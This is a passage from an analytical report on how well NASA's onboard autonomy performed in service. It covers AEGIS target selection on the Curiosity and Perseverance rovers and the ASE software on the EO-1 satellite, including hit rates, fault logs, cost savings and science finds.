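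For the same reason, the operating record doesn't show when AEGIS passes over an unusual rock that nobody thought to ask for, which may be the most important kind of error. The log records which rock AEGIS chose and what the laser found there, so a shot into soil counts as a miss. But if a scene contains plenty of pale bedrock and one strange dark stone, and AEGIS picks the bedrock, the log records a success. A scientist may notice the stone in the source image the next day, but the success rate doesn't change.

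*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that AEGIS selects targets by the scientists' preferences and does not reason about the mission's objectives or possible geological explanations. A hit rate measures how faithfully AEGIS applies those preferences, and the scientists have to judge whether the preferences were good.

### Three more years of driving

Over sols 1343 to 2830, AEGIS hit the preferred target more than 86% of the time, against less than 20% for blind targeting, according to JPL's project page. (The page describes this as the first four years of Curiosity's operations. It was the first four years of AEGIS on Curiosity, from May 2016 to the middle of 2020.)

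The longer period includes the first year, so the rate in the later years must have been somewhat below 86%. If AEGIS chose targets at a steady pace and the first-year rate was 93%, the rate over the remaining three years or so averaged about 84%. This estimate is crude because both published figures are lower limits. Some of the decline could be chance, given the small first-year sample.

New terrain is another likely cause. In an interview for Science Friday's *Curiosity Gets An AI Upgrade* (2017), Francis said that the team had found settings that picked outcrop with well over 90% reliability "in the area we're in", and that the rover was approaching a ridge that looked different from the ground it had crossed. Curiosity began to climb Vera Rubin Ridge that September. The first-year figure therefore comes from places that were new to the rover but in a rock formation for which the team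 had already tuned the settings. The four-year figure is a better guide to how well the method works as the geology changes, and a fall from 93% to the mid-80s would be fairly mild.

JPL also gives a broader measure. AEGIS hit outcrop or other rock more than 90% of the time, and blind targeting would have done so less than 40% of the time:

| Sols 1343–2830 | AEGIS | Blind targeting (estimated) | Ratio |
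| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred target | Over 86% | Under 20% | More than 4 |
| Outcrop or other rock | Over 90% | Under 40% | More than 2 |

The advantage over blind targeting depends on how narrowly the team defines success. AEGIS at least quadrupled the chance of hitting the material scientists had asked for, but only slightly more than doubled the chance of hitting rock. The second comparison depends less on the team's preferences, so it is probably safer to quote. AEGIS's hit rates for the preferred material and for rock are also close together, which suggests that when it missed the preferred material, it more often hit something other than rock than a different kind of rock. This conflicts with Francis's 2017 remark that its misses were "almost as good", though that remark was about the first year.

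### Two out of two for pointing refinement

Much less evidence is available for pointing refinement. The team used this mode twice in the first year, and Popular Science reports that both times it corrected a shot that would have missed. Two successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a mode that worked only half the time would succeed twice in a row one time in four. Francis and Estlin wrote that by March 2018 the mode had improved the aim in every run and had kept ChemCam from missing in some of them, but they do not give the number of runs.

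Each of these runs is easier to judge than a choice of rock, however, because it has its own baseline. The team knows where it told the laser to point, and the close-up picture shows where the laser would have hit without the correction, so anyone can compare that position with the corrected one. A handful of runs is therefore more informative here than it would be for target selection, but it would still take more than two to estimate a failure rate.

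### Did ChemCam really fire 25% more often?

According to JPL's project page, AEGIS increased ChemCam's observation rate by 25%, from an average of 255 laser shots per sol to 311, although those figures amount to a 22% increase. The 2017 paper reported a larger increase, from 256 to 327, or 28%. The page's later figures probably cover a longer period, but the page gives no dates.

Some accounts describe these numbers as something other than shots. Yirka writes that ChemCam's "targeting" rose from 256 to 327 per day, and *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023) calls the numbers collections per sol. They cannot be targets, because Maurice, Clegg and colleagues, in *ChemCam Activities and Discoveries during the Nominal Mission of Mars Science Laboratory*, count only about 650 targets in the first 800 sols. Those targets yielded more than 188,000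 spectra, or about 290 each.

Three milestones make it possible to check the claim. The first is Maurice and colleagues' total for sol 800, if each spectrum represents one shot. NASA's *Sols 1516-1520* reports that ChemCam passed 400,000 shots with a measurement in the sol 1516 plan. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Pew! Pew! Curiosity’s ChemCam zaps a half million Martian rocks* (2017) puts the 500,000th shot on sol 1821. Dividing the shots by the sols between milestones gives:

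| Period | Shots | Shots per sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landing to sol 800 | About 188,000 | 235 |
| Sol 800 to sol 1516 | About 212,000 | 296 |
| Sol 1516 to sol 1821 | About 100,000 | 328 |

The last rate agrees almost exactly with the paper's 327. The "before" figure of 256 is very probably an average over the whole mission until AEGIS entered routine use on sol 1343. If ChemCam fired at the higher rate from then until sol 1516, the totals in the table imply that it had fired about 343,000 shots before AEGIS, or 256 per sol since landing.

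That average includes the first 800 sols, when ChemCam fired much less. Between sol 800 and sol 1343, it fired about 286 times per sol on the same assumption. The rise from there to 328 is about 15%, though this estimate could be off by a few percentage points because the milestones are round numbers. ChemCam's firing rate had clearly risen before AEGIS began choosing its targets, so comparing later firing with the average since landing would overstate the increase under AEGIS by including that earlier rise.

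The true increase may be even smaller. ChemCam lost its normal autofocus on sols 799 to 801, and Maurice and colleagues report about six months of degraded performance before new software restored it by sol 983. If the instrument fired less during those months, its rate just before AEGIS was introduced was higher than 286.

A rough count of AEGIS's own shots supports the same conclusion. Some 90 targets in the first 13 months, at about 290 shots each, would add about 67 shots per sol. This is close to the 71 that the paper reports, but well above the rise of about 42 compared with the period just before AEGIS. One likely reason is that some AEGIS measurements replaced blind ones. The scientists were already firing the laser after drives, so AEGIS often improved a shot that Curiosity would have taken anyway. Francis and Estlin state that nobody would have observed these targets without onboard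 autonomy, which can still be true of the particular rocks.

Over the same years, the mission also adapted its procedures and exploration strategy to AEGIS, as Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Incorporating AEGIS autonomous science into mars science laboratory rover mission operations*. The number of shots also depends on the size of the raster. In the sol 1516 plan, scientists chose a 25-point ChemCam grid for a target called Ship Island. At 30 shots a point, that is 750 shots, nearly three times as many as a nine-point grid on an AEGIS target. A few more such grids would raise the average even without AEGIS.

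According to JPL, Curiosity's project leaders cited AEGIS as a key reason for the rover's increased productivity when they applied for funding to extend the mission. AEGIS very probably helped ChemCam collect more data, and more of that data came from rock. The evidence for a 25% increase is weaker, because most of the comparison depends on the choice of baseline.

### From Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel

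The Perseverance team includes AEGIS in most plans with a drive, unless energy is very short or another activity needs the time. In their 2024 paper on SuperCam, Francis and colleagues report how often the team ran AEGIS, but they give no figure equivalent to Curiosity's 93% and do not compare AEGIS with blind targeting.

They describe in detail an 83-sol stretch of driving, from sol 1092 to sol 1175, in which the rover covered 2.44 kilometres between places the team called Bunsen Peak and Bright Angel.

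| Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Uplink plans | 48 |
| Plans that used AEGIS | 45 |
| Plans in which AEGIS picked half or more of the laser targets | 35 |
| Plans in which AEGIS picked all of them | 12 |
| Laser targets picked by people | 56 |
| Laser targets picked by AEGIS | 56 |

The mission's strategy requires Perseverance to cover long distances, and a drive can take up so much of a plan that scientists have to drop some of the measurements they would have made before it. In the 12 plans where AEGIS picked every target, SuperCam would otherwise have made no targeted laser measurements. Over the whole route, AEGIS picked one target for about every 44 metres of driving. Including the targets people picked, there was one for about every 22 metres.

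AEGIS chose half of the targets, but that share reflects the schedule more than the quality of its choices. Scientists chose targets before a drive, from pictures they had studied, while AEGIS chose from different scenes after the drive. Its share rose because the scientists had less time for their own targets.

This campaign was also unusual because it supplied about a third of the 170 targets in about a tenth of the time between the first operational use of AEGIS on Perseverance and September 2024. AEGIS was used much less when the rover stayed in one place to study or sample a rock.

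The campaign numbers are good evidence that AEGIS can keep up a chemical survey while the rover is moving fast. SuperCam measures AEGIS targets with the same settings it uses for targets chosen by people, so scientists can combine the two sets of data. But the counts don't show how many of the 56 AEGIS targets were the pale outcrop the team preferred, or whether people would have found time for some of them without AEGIS.

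### When the palest thing in view is soil

Perseverance's default scene profile favours light-toned outcrop. Francis and colleagues report that when there is none, AEGIS commonly picks a loose rock if the scene contains reasonable ones. They count this as good performance because scientists can still learn something about the area from a loose rock.

When the loose rocks are few, small, dark or in shadow, Rockster may mistakenly draw an outline that includes some of the soil between them. The default profile favors bright targets, and the soil is paler than the stones, so that patch of ground can rank first. If the team had asked for dark targets in the same scene, the ranking would have favored the stones.

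AEGIS seems more likely to pick soil when the soil has a rough texture. Francis and colleagues suggest that rough ground gives Rockster more edges to join into closed shapes. They describe soil picks as a small minority of cases and do not give a number, but they say the rate changes with the terrain and rises where rock is sparse. A single percentage for the whole mission would hide this variation. AEGIS is least reliable where good rocks are hardest to find, and a blind shot would also do badly there.

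AEGIS cannot detect when brightness is no longer a good guide to outcrop. The team usually learns what the ground looks like from the same pictures AEGIS has already used, so it is too late to change the profile for that run.

Francis and colleagues point out that a soil measurement is still useful and that the SuperCam team sometimes asks for one. That is a fair reason not to worry much about these misses, but counting them as successes would be a poor way to score the software, because almost any material on Mars would then count. Curiosity's preferred-target rate is more informative because the scientists had said in advance what they wanted.

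### Runs that end without a target

In a few runs on Perseverance, AEGIS selected no target because its filters had removed every candidate, for example for having an unreliable distance estimate.

When no target passes AEGIS's filters, the run comes back empty and the mission loses the time set aside for the measurement, though a laser shot at the wrong distance would probably have been useless anyway. Loosening the filters would reduce the number of empty runs. Some of the extra measurements would be good, but others would hit soil or fail because the laser was out of focus. Francis and colleagues do not report how many runs came back empty, so it is impossible to say whether the present settings are too strict.

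The team can at least tell from an empty result that something went wrong. But AEGIS follows the same steps and reports a top-ranked target in the same way whether it picks a patch of pale soil or a slab of bedrock, so the scientists find out which it picked only when they look at the picture.

### Trouble with the light

On Curiosity, AEGIS also sometimes mistook a rock's shadow for part of the rock. Government Executive and Emspak both report this error, but neither says how often it occurred.

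A shadow inside the outline would distort several of the measurements that AEGIS uses for ranking. The target would seem larger, darker and less even in texture than it is. If AEGIS is set to prefer bright rocks, it might rank a good piece of bedrock below a worse one whose shadow fell outside its outline. The laser could also hit near the edge of the rock or miss it, because AEGIS aims near the middle of the outline, and a long shadow would shift that point. This could happen even on familiar terrain, where the same rock might be measured correctly in the early afternoon and incorrectly a few hours later.

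The other failure was the Perseverance drive that ended with the sun in the camera's view and left AEGIS without a target. The team had chosen the camera's direction before the drive, but the rover was finding its own path, so they didn't know exactly where it would stop or how it would be tilted. The direction was reasonable for level ground but not for the place where the rover stopped.

Changing the ranking preferences would not have helped, because almost no targets were left to rank. The cause was obvious from the picture sent back to Earth, so the team could correct the camera's direction for later drives. This made a repeat less likely, but whenever the rover chose its own path, the team still had to guess how it would be oriented when AEGIS took its picture.

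## Operating record of EO-1

EO-1's operators adopted ASE as their main planning and control system in November 2004, six months after its last validation test. JPL dates the software's round-the-clock use from January 2005. ASE kept that role until NASA powered the satellite down on 30 March 2017 for lack of fuel, according to NASA's *The Little Satellite That Could*.

ASE ran the satellite throughout that period but seldom chose the targets. For the great majority of images, people or software on the ground picked the location, and ASE only scheduled the observation and issued the commands.

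### How often EO-1 redirected itself

JPL lists these totals for the mission, to which the percentages add a sense of scale:

| | Number | Compared with all images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images taken | 67,104 | 100% |
| Images requested through the sensorweb | 5,971 | 8.9% |
| Science scenarios run on board | 1,470 | 2.2% |
| Scenarios with a positive trigger | 257 | 0.4% |

The sensorweb is a network in which software on Earth collects alerts from other satellites and ground sensors and requests follow-up images from EO-1. A science scenario is most likely a planned sequence in which EO-1 took an image, ran a classifier on it and responded if it found an event. If so, EO-1's own detections triggered a response at most 257 times in over 12 years, while the sensorweb redirected the satellite about 23 times as often.

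A satellite that watches volcanoes and lakes for change should find none most of the time, so a positive result in roughly one scenario out of six is not a poor rate.

*The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007) reports more than 1,500 cases in which ASE analysed an image and triggered another observation, which is more than all the scenarios JPL lists for the whole mission. The 2007 figure probably includes runs that found nothing, but this still leaves a small discrepancy.

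The image total is also a little uncertain. NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, a 2019 retrospective by the project team, credits ASE with all 67,000 images. That is about 105 a week from January 2005, close to the rate operators had already reached. But by early 2006 Sherwood and colleagues had counted more than 27,000 data collections, most of them from before ASE. If the 67,000 images include those earlier collections, ASE's share is nearer 44,000.

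### Erebus, where the satellite made the choice

The clearest example of a purely onboard choice is the test of 7 May 2004 on Mount Erebus. People had chosen the volcano, the detector and the possible follow-up targets. Davies, Chien and colleagues report in *Maximizing Mission Science Return Through Use of Spacecraft Autonomy* that the heat detector found the lava lake, and CASPER then scheduled another image of Erebus and dropped a routine one of Stromboli to make room. The second image, taken seven hours after the first, also showed heat.

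Scientists had the first result within two hours. They later confirmed from the data that the heat was real, as SatNews (2009) reports. JPL's *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano* pointed out that it could otherwise take months to learn that a remote volcano was active. Erebus was already known to be active, and the team picked it because its lava lake was a steady source of heat. This made it a good test of the response but an easy one for the detector. Later in 2004, ASE took a series of images of the Mount St Helens eruption in which each detection prompted the next observation.

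### The sensorweb

In the sensorweb, sources other than EO-1 made the first detection. *Artificial Intelligence in the NASA Volcano Sensorweb* (Davies, Chien and colleagues, 2015) lists about 168,000 volcano alerts between 2004 and 2015. About 40% came from the centres that warn aircraft about volcanic ash, and most of the rest came from software that looks for hot spots in other satellites' data. Seismometers, tiltmeters and gas sensors supplied a small share.

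Scientists wrote the rules that turned alerts into requests. For Kilauea in Hawaii, which is often active, a volcanologist might require high-confidence alerts from several systems. For a quieter volcano such as Piton de la Fournaise, one low-confidence alert might be enough. ASPEN, the ground version of CASPER, then tried to fit the request into EO-1's schedule. The fastest response, to a seismic alert from Mount St Helens on 3 July 2005, took two hours.

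According to NASA, more than 35% of the images triggered this way showed active heat, over 100 times the rate for MODIS, an instrument that surveys the whole planet continuously. The comparison favors EO-1 because most of the area MODIS surveys has no volcanoes. Routine EO-1 images of the same volcanoes would have been a fairer baseline, and would presumably have shown heat much more often than MODIS does. Erebus alone accounts for 970 of the volcano images, and its lava lake was nearly always present.

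### Nyamulagira, December 2006

The best-documented case, which combines both routes, is the eruption of Nyamulagira, a volcano in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that began on 27 November 2006. Scientists at the Goma Volcano Observatory needed to know where the lava was coming out, because that would determine which towns and roads it might reach. But armed conflict kept them away from the site, and ash and gas made helicopter flights very difficult.

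The steps below come from *Rapid Response to Volcanic Eruptions with an Autonomous Sensor Web* (Davies, Castaño and colleagues, 2008) and from NASA Earth Observatory.

| Date | Step | Decided by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 December | Scientists send out an urgent request for satellite images | People |
| Around 2 December | The ash advisory centre in Toulouse reports a plume | People |
| Around 2 December | The sensorweb picks up the report and schedules an image for EO-1's next opportunity | Ground software |
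| 4 December | The heat detector finds hot pixels, and ASE sends a summary and schedules another image for 7 December | Onboard software |
| 5 December | Ashley Davies, ASE's lead scientist, makes maps from the full data and sends them to Goma, France and Italy | A person |
| After 5 December | Modellers in Italy revise their lava forecast, and the observatory moves resources away from the eastern side | People |

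In the images, the main vent was about two kilometres from where the observatory had estimated. With the old position, the model had predicted lava flows to both the east and the southwest. With the new position, it predicted no flow to the east and a higher chance of lava reaching the town of Sake and the region's only major paved road. The eruption was short, and the lava reached neither the town nor the road. "I don't know if this actually saved lives," Davies told NASA Earth Observatory.

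Davies also called it the first time the system had shown "a vastly superior response to the normal way of doing business", according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Improving the Sensor Web*. Davies was already phoning the operator to request an image when an email showed that the sensorweb had done so. The dates support a more modest claim, because EO-1's next opportunity was on 4 December either way and a prompt phone call might have produced the same picture that day. The automatic request guarded against the chance that nobody was at a desk or that a slot had filled up.

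The onboard software contributed the early summary and the image of 7 December. The finding that changed the forecast came from the full image of 4 December, which a person aligned by hand with the shoreline of Lake Kivu.

### A flood on the Brahmaputra, and a lake in Wisconsin

The flood version of the sensorweb captured flooding on the Brahmaputra River in India in August 2003. Sherwood and colleagues describe how it worked:

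1. Scientists chose stretches of river whose shape they knew well, because the extent of the water there shows how much is flowing through (people).
2. The Dartmouth Flood Observatory's system flagged floods in data from QuikSCAT, a radar satellite that can see through cloud (ground software).
3. The sensorweb matched an alert to one of the chosen sites and requested an image (ground software).
4. Planning software on Earth fitted the request into the schedule, and EO-1 took the image (ground software).
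5. Scientists received and studied the data (people).

EO-1 took the Brahmaputra image on commands from the ground because ASE was not yet taking images. In later years, ASE could reject a request if the satellite lacked the resources for it. Sherwood and colleagues print the image but don't give the response time or say whether anyone used it during the flood.

On 12 May 2004, EO-1 ran an onboard test on Lake Monona in Wisconsin. People chose the lake, the classifier and the response in advance. The satellite photographed the lake, ran the snow and ice classifier, and targeted the lake again because of the result. JPL logged the test as a success, but the log doesn't record how much water the software found or whether it classified the water correctly.

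During the 2011 floods in Thailand, the sensorweb used MODIS images of the flooded region to determine where to point EO-1 and several commercial satellites. The project team reports that this at least doubled how often it obtained detailed images of the flooded areas.

### How often the classifiers were right

There is little evidence of how accurate the classifiers were in flight. The 2019 retrospective shows an expert's labels for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin next to the output of the hand-written and trained classifiers. The maps look broadly alike, but NASA gives no error rates. JPL's totals don't show how many of the 257 positive triggers were correct, and they can't show how many events the software missed. The comparison on 50 labelled test images, made before the classifiers flew, is therefore still better evidence of accuracy than the 12 years of operation that followed.

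Measuring the error rate in flight would have required someone to label a sample of the images by hand, including those in which the software had found nothing.

Most of the heat detector's false alarms came from real heat sources other than its intended targets. Davies and colleagues report that it picked up burning fields, forest fires, oil fires and industrial sites. The early summary did not locate the heat precisely enough to rule these out, so the team would initially announce only that EO-1 had detected a heat source. About a day later, they could use the satellite's pointing data to map the hot pixels.

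Cloud was a harder problem. In August 2007, MODIS data revealed heat at Manda Hararo in Ethiopia, and the sensorweb tasked EO-1 with observing the site. An operator at JPL manually requested more observations. Cloud repeatedly covered the vent and the new lava, so neither of EO-1's cameras could image them. Alerts from radar satellites or seismometers can also direct EO-1 to a site, but it still needs a clear view.

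Cloud can also make an active volcano look quiet. To catch this, ASE could run the cloud detector whenever the heat detector found nothing. Davies and colleagues describe that check for daytime scenes only, so the satellite could discard a night image of a cloud-covered eruption before anyone saw it.

JPL argued that discarding cloudy images and taking others would double the number of usable ones, since cloud covers more than half of the middle latitudes at any time. This is an optimistic calculation rather than a measured result. If half of all images are cloudy, half of the replacements will be too, so one retry raises the chance of a clear image from 50% to 75% and uses another observation slot.

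### What went wrong in service

By July 2005, JPL had counted about 25 anomalies in 22 months, four of which cost the mission images. They were more frequent after new software releases. JPL describes 14 of them, including these eight from the period after operators adopted ASE:

| Date | What failed | How it came to light | What put it right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 November 2004 | A ground procedure gave the wrong memory address, so CASPER loaded random values as the day's requests | CASPER could not use the file | CASPER went back to its existing plan |
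| 1 December 2004 | Part of a late request arrived too close to its start time, and CASPER dropped the image | Not stated | The ground team set a deadline for sending requests |
| 6 December 2004 | Planners gave two images the same file number | The recorder and SCL reported errors | The ground team added a check for duplicates |
| 31 January 2005 | CASPER deleted a ground contact after operators switched on the transmitter by hand | The contact did not start | Later contacts worked, and the team removed the faulty rule |
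| 7 February 2005 | A heat summary overwrote memory that CASPER needed | The processor reset | The ground team moved the summary |
| 21 February 2005 | CASPER kept deleting images, eleven in all | No images arrived | Operators stopped ASE and corrected it |
| 2 May 2005 | New ground software deleted a request file while CASPER was reading it, and CASPER stopped | Two contacts did not start | Operators made contact by hand and shut ASE down |
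| 19 June 2005 | CASPER opened the instrument covers without planning to close them, then began deleting images | SCL found the covers open before a turn | SCL closed them |

The onboard software recovered fully by itself in two of the eight cases. In most of the others, the ground team had to find the cause and change the software or a procedure. Three times, the first sign of trouble was that a contact failed to start or no images came down, which is harder for people to notice than an error message.

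Five of the eight began with an action by operators or their tools. CASPER's plan depended on knowing the state of the satellite and its files, and the ground team could change either without realising that this would affect CASPER.

The June fault is the best evidence that the layers of checks worked. SCL had a rule against turning with the covers open, so it closed them first, which also cleared the conflict that had made CASPER delete images. A similar underlying error had occurred in February, but nothing on board could correct it then.

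JPL's list ends there, so it covers the first eight months of regular use but not the nearly 12 years that followed. Faults are usually most common early on, so the later record was probably better, but the list doesn't show whether it was.

### What people saw, and when

Scientists first received a summary, which for a volcano contained the readings from its hot pixels. From these readings they could estimate how intense the eruption was and how fast lava was coming out. EO-1 sent the summary with routine engineering data at the next contact, and JPL often had it within 90 minutes of the image. ASE could also send a thumbnail of the classifier's map.

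People could not properly check the software's choices until the full image arrived later. In 2004 the image took more than two weeks to reach JPL, but by 2007 it took about 24 hours. Faster transmission and data handling on the ground, with help from NASA's Goddard centre and the US Geological Survey, shortened the delay. ASE's choices had little to do with it.

People could change what EO-1 looked at next by altering the rules that linked alerts to requests, or by having an operator insert an image at short notice. They also ranked the targets for the coming week. Before ASE, they had to choose individual images with the satellite's limits in mind, but afterwards they only had to set priorities, and ASPEN worked out which images would fit.

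Scientists continued to add targets from news reports and messages from colleagues throughout the mission, including eruptions in the Afar region between 2006 and 2011 and at Puyehue-Cordón Caulle in Chile in 2011 and 2012. JPL's totals don't separate these requests from the rest or show how often a summary led someone to change a priority.

### Savings without a control

No comparable satellite flew without ASE, so EO-1 can be compared only with its own earlier years. JPL reports that reaction times fell from several days to several hours, which is believable for the onboard responses given how slow the old process was. ASE's effect on the mission as a whole is harder to isolate because the sensorweb, the ground planner and faster data delivery all arrived within a few years of one another.

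The savings are better documented. EO-1's flight operations team estimated the annual cost of running the mission with and without ASE, and Sherwood and colleagues published the result:

| Annual cost | Without ASE | With ASE | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission planning and writing commands | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Observation planning | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

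The team based the "without" column on actual spending where it could. It then ran the satellite within the lower budget from October 2005 to February 2006, which is good evidence for the other column. Sherwood and colleagues attribute the first saving to a smaller staff, but don't say how many jobs were involved. They add that the mission needed fewer operators at weekends. EO-1's total operating cost fell by $2 million between the 2005 and 2006 budget years, and mission manager Dan Mandl credited ASE with about half of that.

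This saving came from automating work that people had done by hand, and very little of it depended on the satellite choosing its own targets. Much of the automation used ASPEN on the ground. When hardware faults disabled two ground stations that normally handled more than half of EO-1's contacts, the same automation helped the team produce new schedules within hours. Later, a better model of how Hyperion heated up let ASPEN schedule images at a one-third higher rate.

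JPL's largest claim is that ASE increased the science return more than 100-fold. The team divided 97,350 megabytes of images of volcanoes, ice and floods by the 837 megabytes of summaries that ASE extracted from them, which gives 116. This ratio measures how much smaller the summaries were than the images. It equals the gain in science only if a summary is as useful as the full image. At Nyamulagira the summary was less useful, because the vent's position came from the full image.

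The same report values EO-1's images at $2.4 million a year, based on what customers paid, and cautiously assumes a tenfold increase in science instead of the claimed hundredfold. This gives a gain of $108 million over five years, compared with $5 million from lower operating costs. But customers paid that price for full images, and JPL offers no evidence that any would have paid it for a 20-kilobyte summary.

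## Case reports of how rover teams used the returned data

### What comes back after a run

The rovers send home both the image that AEGIS searched and the measurement that followed, whereas EO-1 could delete an image before anyone saw it. People can therefore usually work out why AEGIS chose a particular rock. For the run on sol 1400, for example, JPL published the navigation-camera picture with a yellow dot on the chosen target, next to ChemCam's close-up of it.

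The coloured outlines in JPL's annotated pictures help explain why the software chose a poor target. If a good rock has no outline, Rockster missed it. If its outline is blue, a filter removed it, perhaps because it was too far away. If the outline is red, the rock passed the filters but another ranked higher, and the scientists may want to change their preferences.

The team also has a record of the settings people sent in the uplink plan. The published descriptions of AEGIS include no random steps, so engineers who run the same version on the same picture with those settings should get the same result.

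After AEGIS picks a rock, scientists often ask for a colour picture of it in the next plan. NASA's *Sols 1416-1417* lists one for a target that AEGIS had picked on sol 1414. Planners also asked for one in August 2025 after an AEGIS shot landed on bedrock, as the space journalist Leonard David reported.

The team receives these data after the laser has fired, and Curiosity may soon drive away. In 2020, Leonard David quoted a mission scientist as saying that by the time the team has analysed a rock's chemistry, the rock is often "just a speck in the rearview mirror". A surprising result is much more useful if the team gets it while the rover is still beside the rock.

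### Chlorine on sol 1612

In February 2017, AEGIS picked the rock on which ChemCam made its highest chlorine reading. NASA planned for the rover to drive on sol 1612, then use AEGIS later in the afternoon to choose a target and fire ChemCam's laser at a three-by-three grid of points. JPL's source for the record is the developers' 2017 paper, so later readings may have been higher.

AEGIS was not set to look for chlorine and could not have detected it in a greyscale picture. In its first months of routine use, AEGIS looked for targets that resembled the Murray mudstone, according to The Planetary Society's *Curiosity update, sols 1373-1427*.

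ChemCam has found other small spots of high chlorine in the same formation, some with 15% or more by weight. *Mars Science Laboratory Observations of Chloride Salts in Gale Crater, Mars* interprets those in bedrock as grains or cement of halite (rock salt). The salt is scattered through the rock and along the edges of veins, and does not form the obvious layers that an evaporating lake might leave.

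If the sol 1612 reading came from such a grain, hitting it was mostly luck, because nine ChemCam spots cover only one to two square millimetres in total. AEGIS helped by getting the laser onto a rock, but the next slab of bedrock might have matched its settings just as well and contained no salt.

It is less clear what the team did about the chlorine. JPL's project page says that it prompted a follow-up campaign, and JPL's 2017 press release says that finds of chlorine and silica helped direct the next day's planning. (The release does not say when AEGIS found the silica.)

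The planning notes from the time don't mention a campaign. In *Sols 1614-1616*, Ken Herkenhoff describes a planning session he chaired, which was delayed by late data. The plan included ChemCam observations of three bedrock targets. The X-ray instrument on the rover's arm would also measure overlapping spots around one of them, Spider Lake, to look for changes in composition. A team might take such measurements after finding a patch of salt, but it might also take them on any good slab, and Herkenhoff mentions neither chlorine nor AEGIS. The rover was due to leave for nearby dunes on sol 1616.

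### Phosphorus, manganese and iron on sol 1662

About seven weeks later, an AEGIS target turned out to be unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron. NASA had scheduled the observation for after a drive on sol 1662, with a quiet day to follow.

This time the planning notes record a second look. In the next plan, the team named the rock Chebeague Island and scheduled ChemCam and one of the colour cameras to observe it before the rover drove off on sol 1664. The plan already included other observations before the drive, so observing the rock again took a slot in the plan but did not delay the rover.

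Herkenhoff calls it "an interesting rock" in *Sols 1664-1665* but doesn't say why. The team may have gone back because of the chemistry, or because the rock looked odd in the pictures.

Again, the settings could not have specified these elements. Minerals rich in iron and manganese are often dark, so AEGIS's usual preference for bright rock, if it was in use, probably made this find less likely. Neither JPL nor Herkenhoff gives the settings for the run.

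### Silica on sol 910

The best-documented case comes from Perseverance. In September 2023 the rover had just entered the Margin Unit, an area of olivine-rich rock of uncertain origin in Jezero crater. On sol 910, AEGIS picked a pale, shiny, partly buried float rock about five centimetres across. The laser data showed that the rock was nearly pure silica.

Beck, Beyssac and colleagues (2025), in *From hydrated silica to quartz*, identify it as the first of six silica-rich targets that stand out among more than 9,000 SuperCam chemical analyses. Only one of the 31 named authors, Raymond Francis, was at JPL, although several others are SuperCam scientists who also work with the AEGIS team. The paper is about the rocks rather than the software, so the researchers had less reason to make AEGIS look good.

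The team needed both infrared and laser data to identify the mineral. The infrared spectrum had a dip at 2.2 micrometres, which can come from hydroxyl (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) bonded to either silicon or aluminium. The laser data showed that the rock was more than 70% silica and averaged less than 2% aluminium oxide, so the hydroxyl was bonded to silicon. The other infrared features best matched chalcedony, a very fine-grained form of silica that contains a little water. Without the infrared measurements that came with the February 2023 upgrade, the team would still have found the silica but probably could not have identified its form.

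| Target | Location | Picked by | Likely mineral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEGIS_910A | Edge of the Margin Unit | AEGIS | Chalcedony, from infrared data |
| Elves_Chasm | Northern Margin Unit | People | Opal, from infrared data |
| Emmons_Glacier | Crater rim | People | Quartz, confirmed by Raman spectroscopy |
| AEGIS_1331B | Crater rim | AEGIS | Quartz, from its likeness to Emmons_Glacier |
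| Margaret_Falls and Owyhigh_Lakes | Crater rim | People | Quartz, from their likeness to Emmons_Glacier |

JPL calls the sol 910 target the first detection of silica formed in an ancient hydrothermal system at Jezero, in which hot water moved through the rock. But the evidence for hot water comes mainly from Emmons_Glacier, a target people picked more than a year later. Its Raman spectrum, which reveals crystal structure, suggested large, well-formed quartz crystals of the kind that grow slowly from warm fluid.

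Chalcedony can form in other ways, so the first rock would have been weaker evidence by itself. Beck and colleagues propose a single hydrothermal system as the simplest explanation for all the targets, but they allow for several separate episodes. They do not know where the rocks came from, since none was still in place.

Unlike the two Curiosity finds, this one probably depended partly on AEGIS's settings. The silica was pale, so the preference for bright targets in Perseverance's default profile would have helped if the team was using that profile. AEGIS picked a small loose stone instead of outcrop, so one of its most important targets would have been a miss if only outcrop counted as a hit.

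The stone was too small to drill, according to EarthSky, and the team planned to look for similar ones. Beck and colleagues recommend sampling such rocks because silica preserves traces of microbes well. They do not say whether the sol 910 result led anyone to choose the later targets.

### A decision to drive on

AEGIS has also helped Perseverance's team decide to leave a site. According to JPL, which cites Verma and colleagues, SuperCam data from AEGIS targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, and the team drove on without taking time to collect a sample. JPL does not give the location, the chemistry or the number of rocks measured.

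The team needed a measurement of typical local rock. AEGIS's criteria were not designed to find this result, but getting it did not depend on luck, because the program usually picks the most prominent pale outcrop and could supply such a measurement. Roger Wiens, who led the SuperCam team, had described this use when AEGIS entered service in 2022. In *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks*, he says that results available right after a drive can alert the team to unusual compositions before the rover moves on.

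AEGIS's choice of target matters much more when the team decides to leave than when they decide to look again. If AEGIS measures an ordinary rock and the team stays, they can correct the mistake by choosing a better one. If they drive on because of that measurement, they may never learn that the right chemistry was a few metres away. The list of permitted actions prevents AEGIS from moving the rover, but it does not limit how far the team relies on AEGIS's measurements when deciding where to go.

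The team also had the pictures and knew the surrounding geology, so the AEGIS data was presumably not its only reason to leave. Without the details, it is hard to say how much the data contributed.

### Planning without knowing where the rover was

On Monday, 30 March 2026, Curiosity's data did not arrive in time for planning, so the geologists had to plan sols 4852 and 4853 without knowing exactly where the rover was. Schwenzer (2026), who led the geology team that day, recalls they thought of AEGIS first. They scheduled two AEGIS observations instead of the usual one and filled the rest of the plan with work that needed no target on the ground, such as watching for dust devils.

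The data arrived by Wednesday and showed a field of blocks with polygon patterns on top. That week ChemCam made three AEGIS observations and four that people had aimed. Schwenzer does not report what the AEGIS shots hit, so we can't tell from this case how well the software chose targets.

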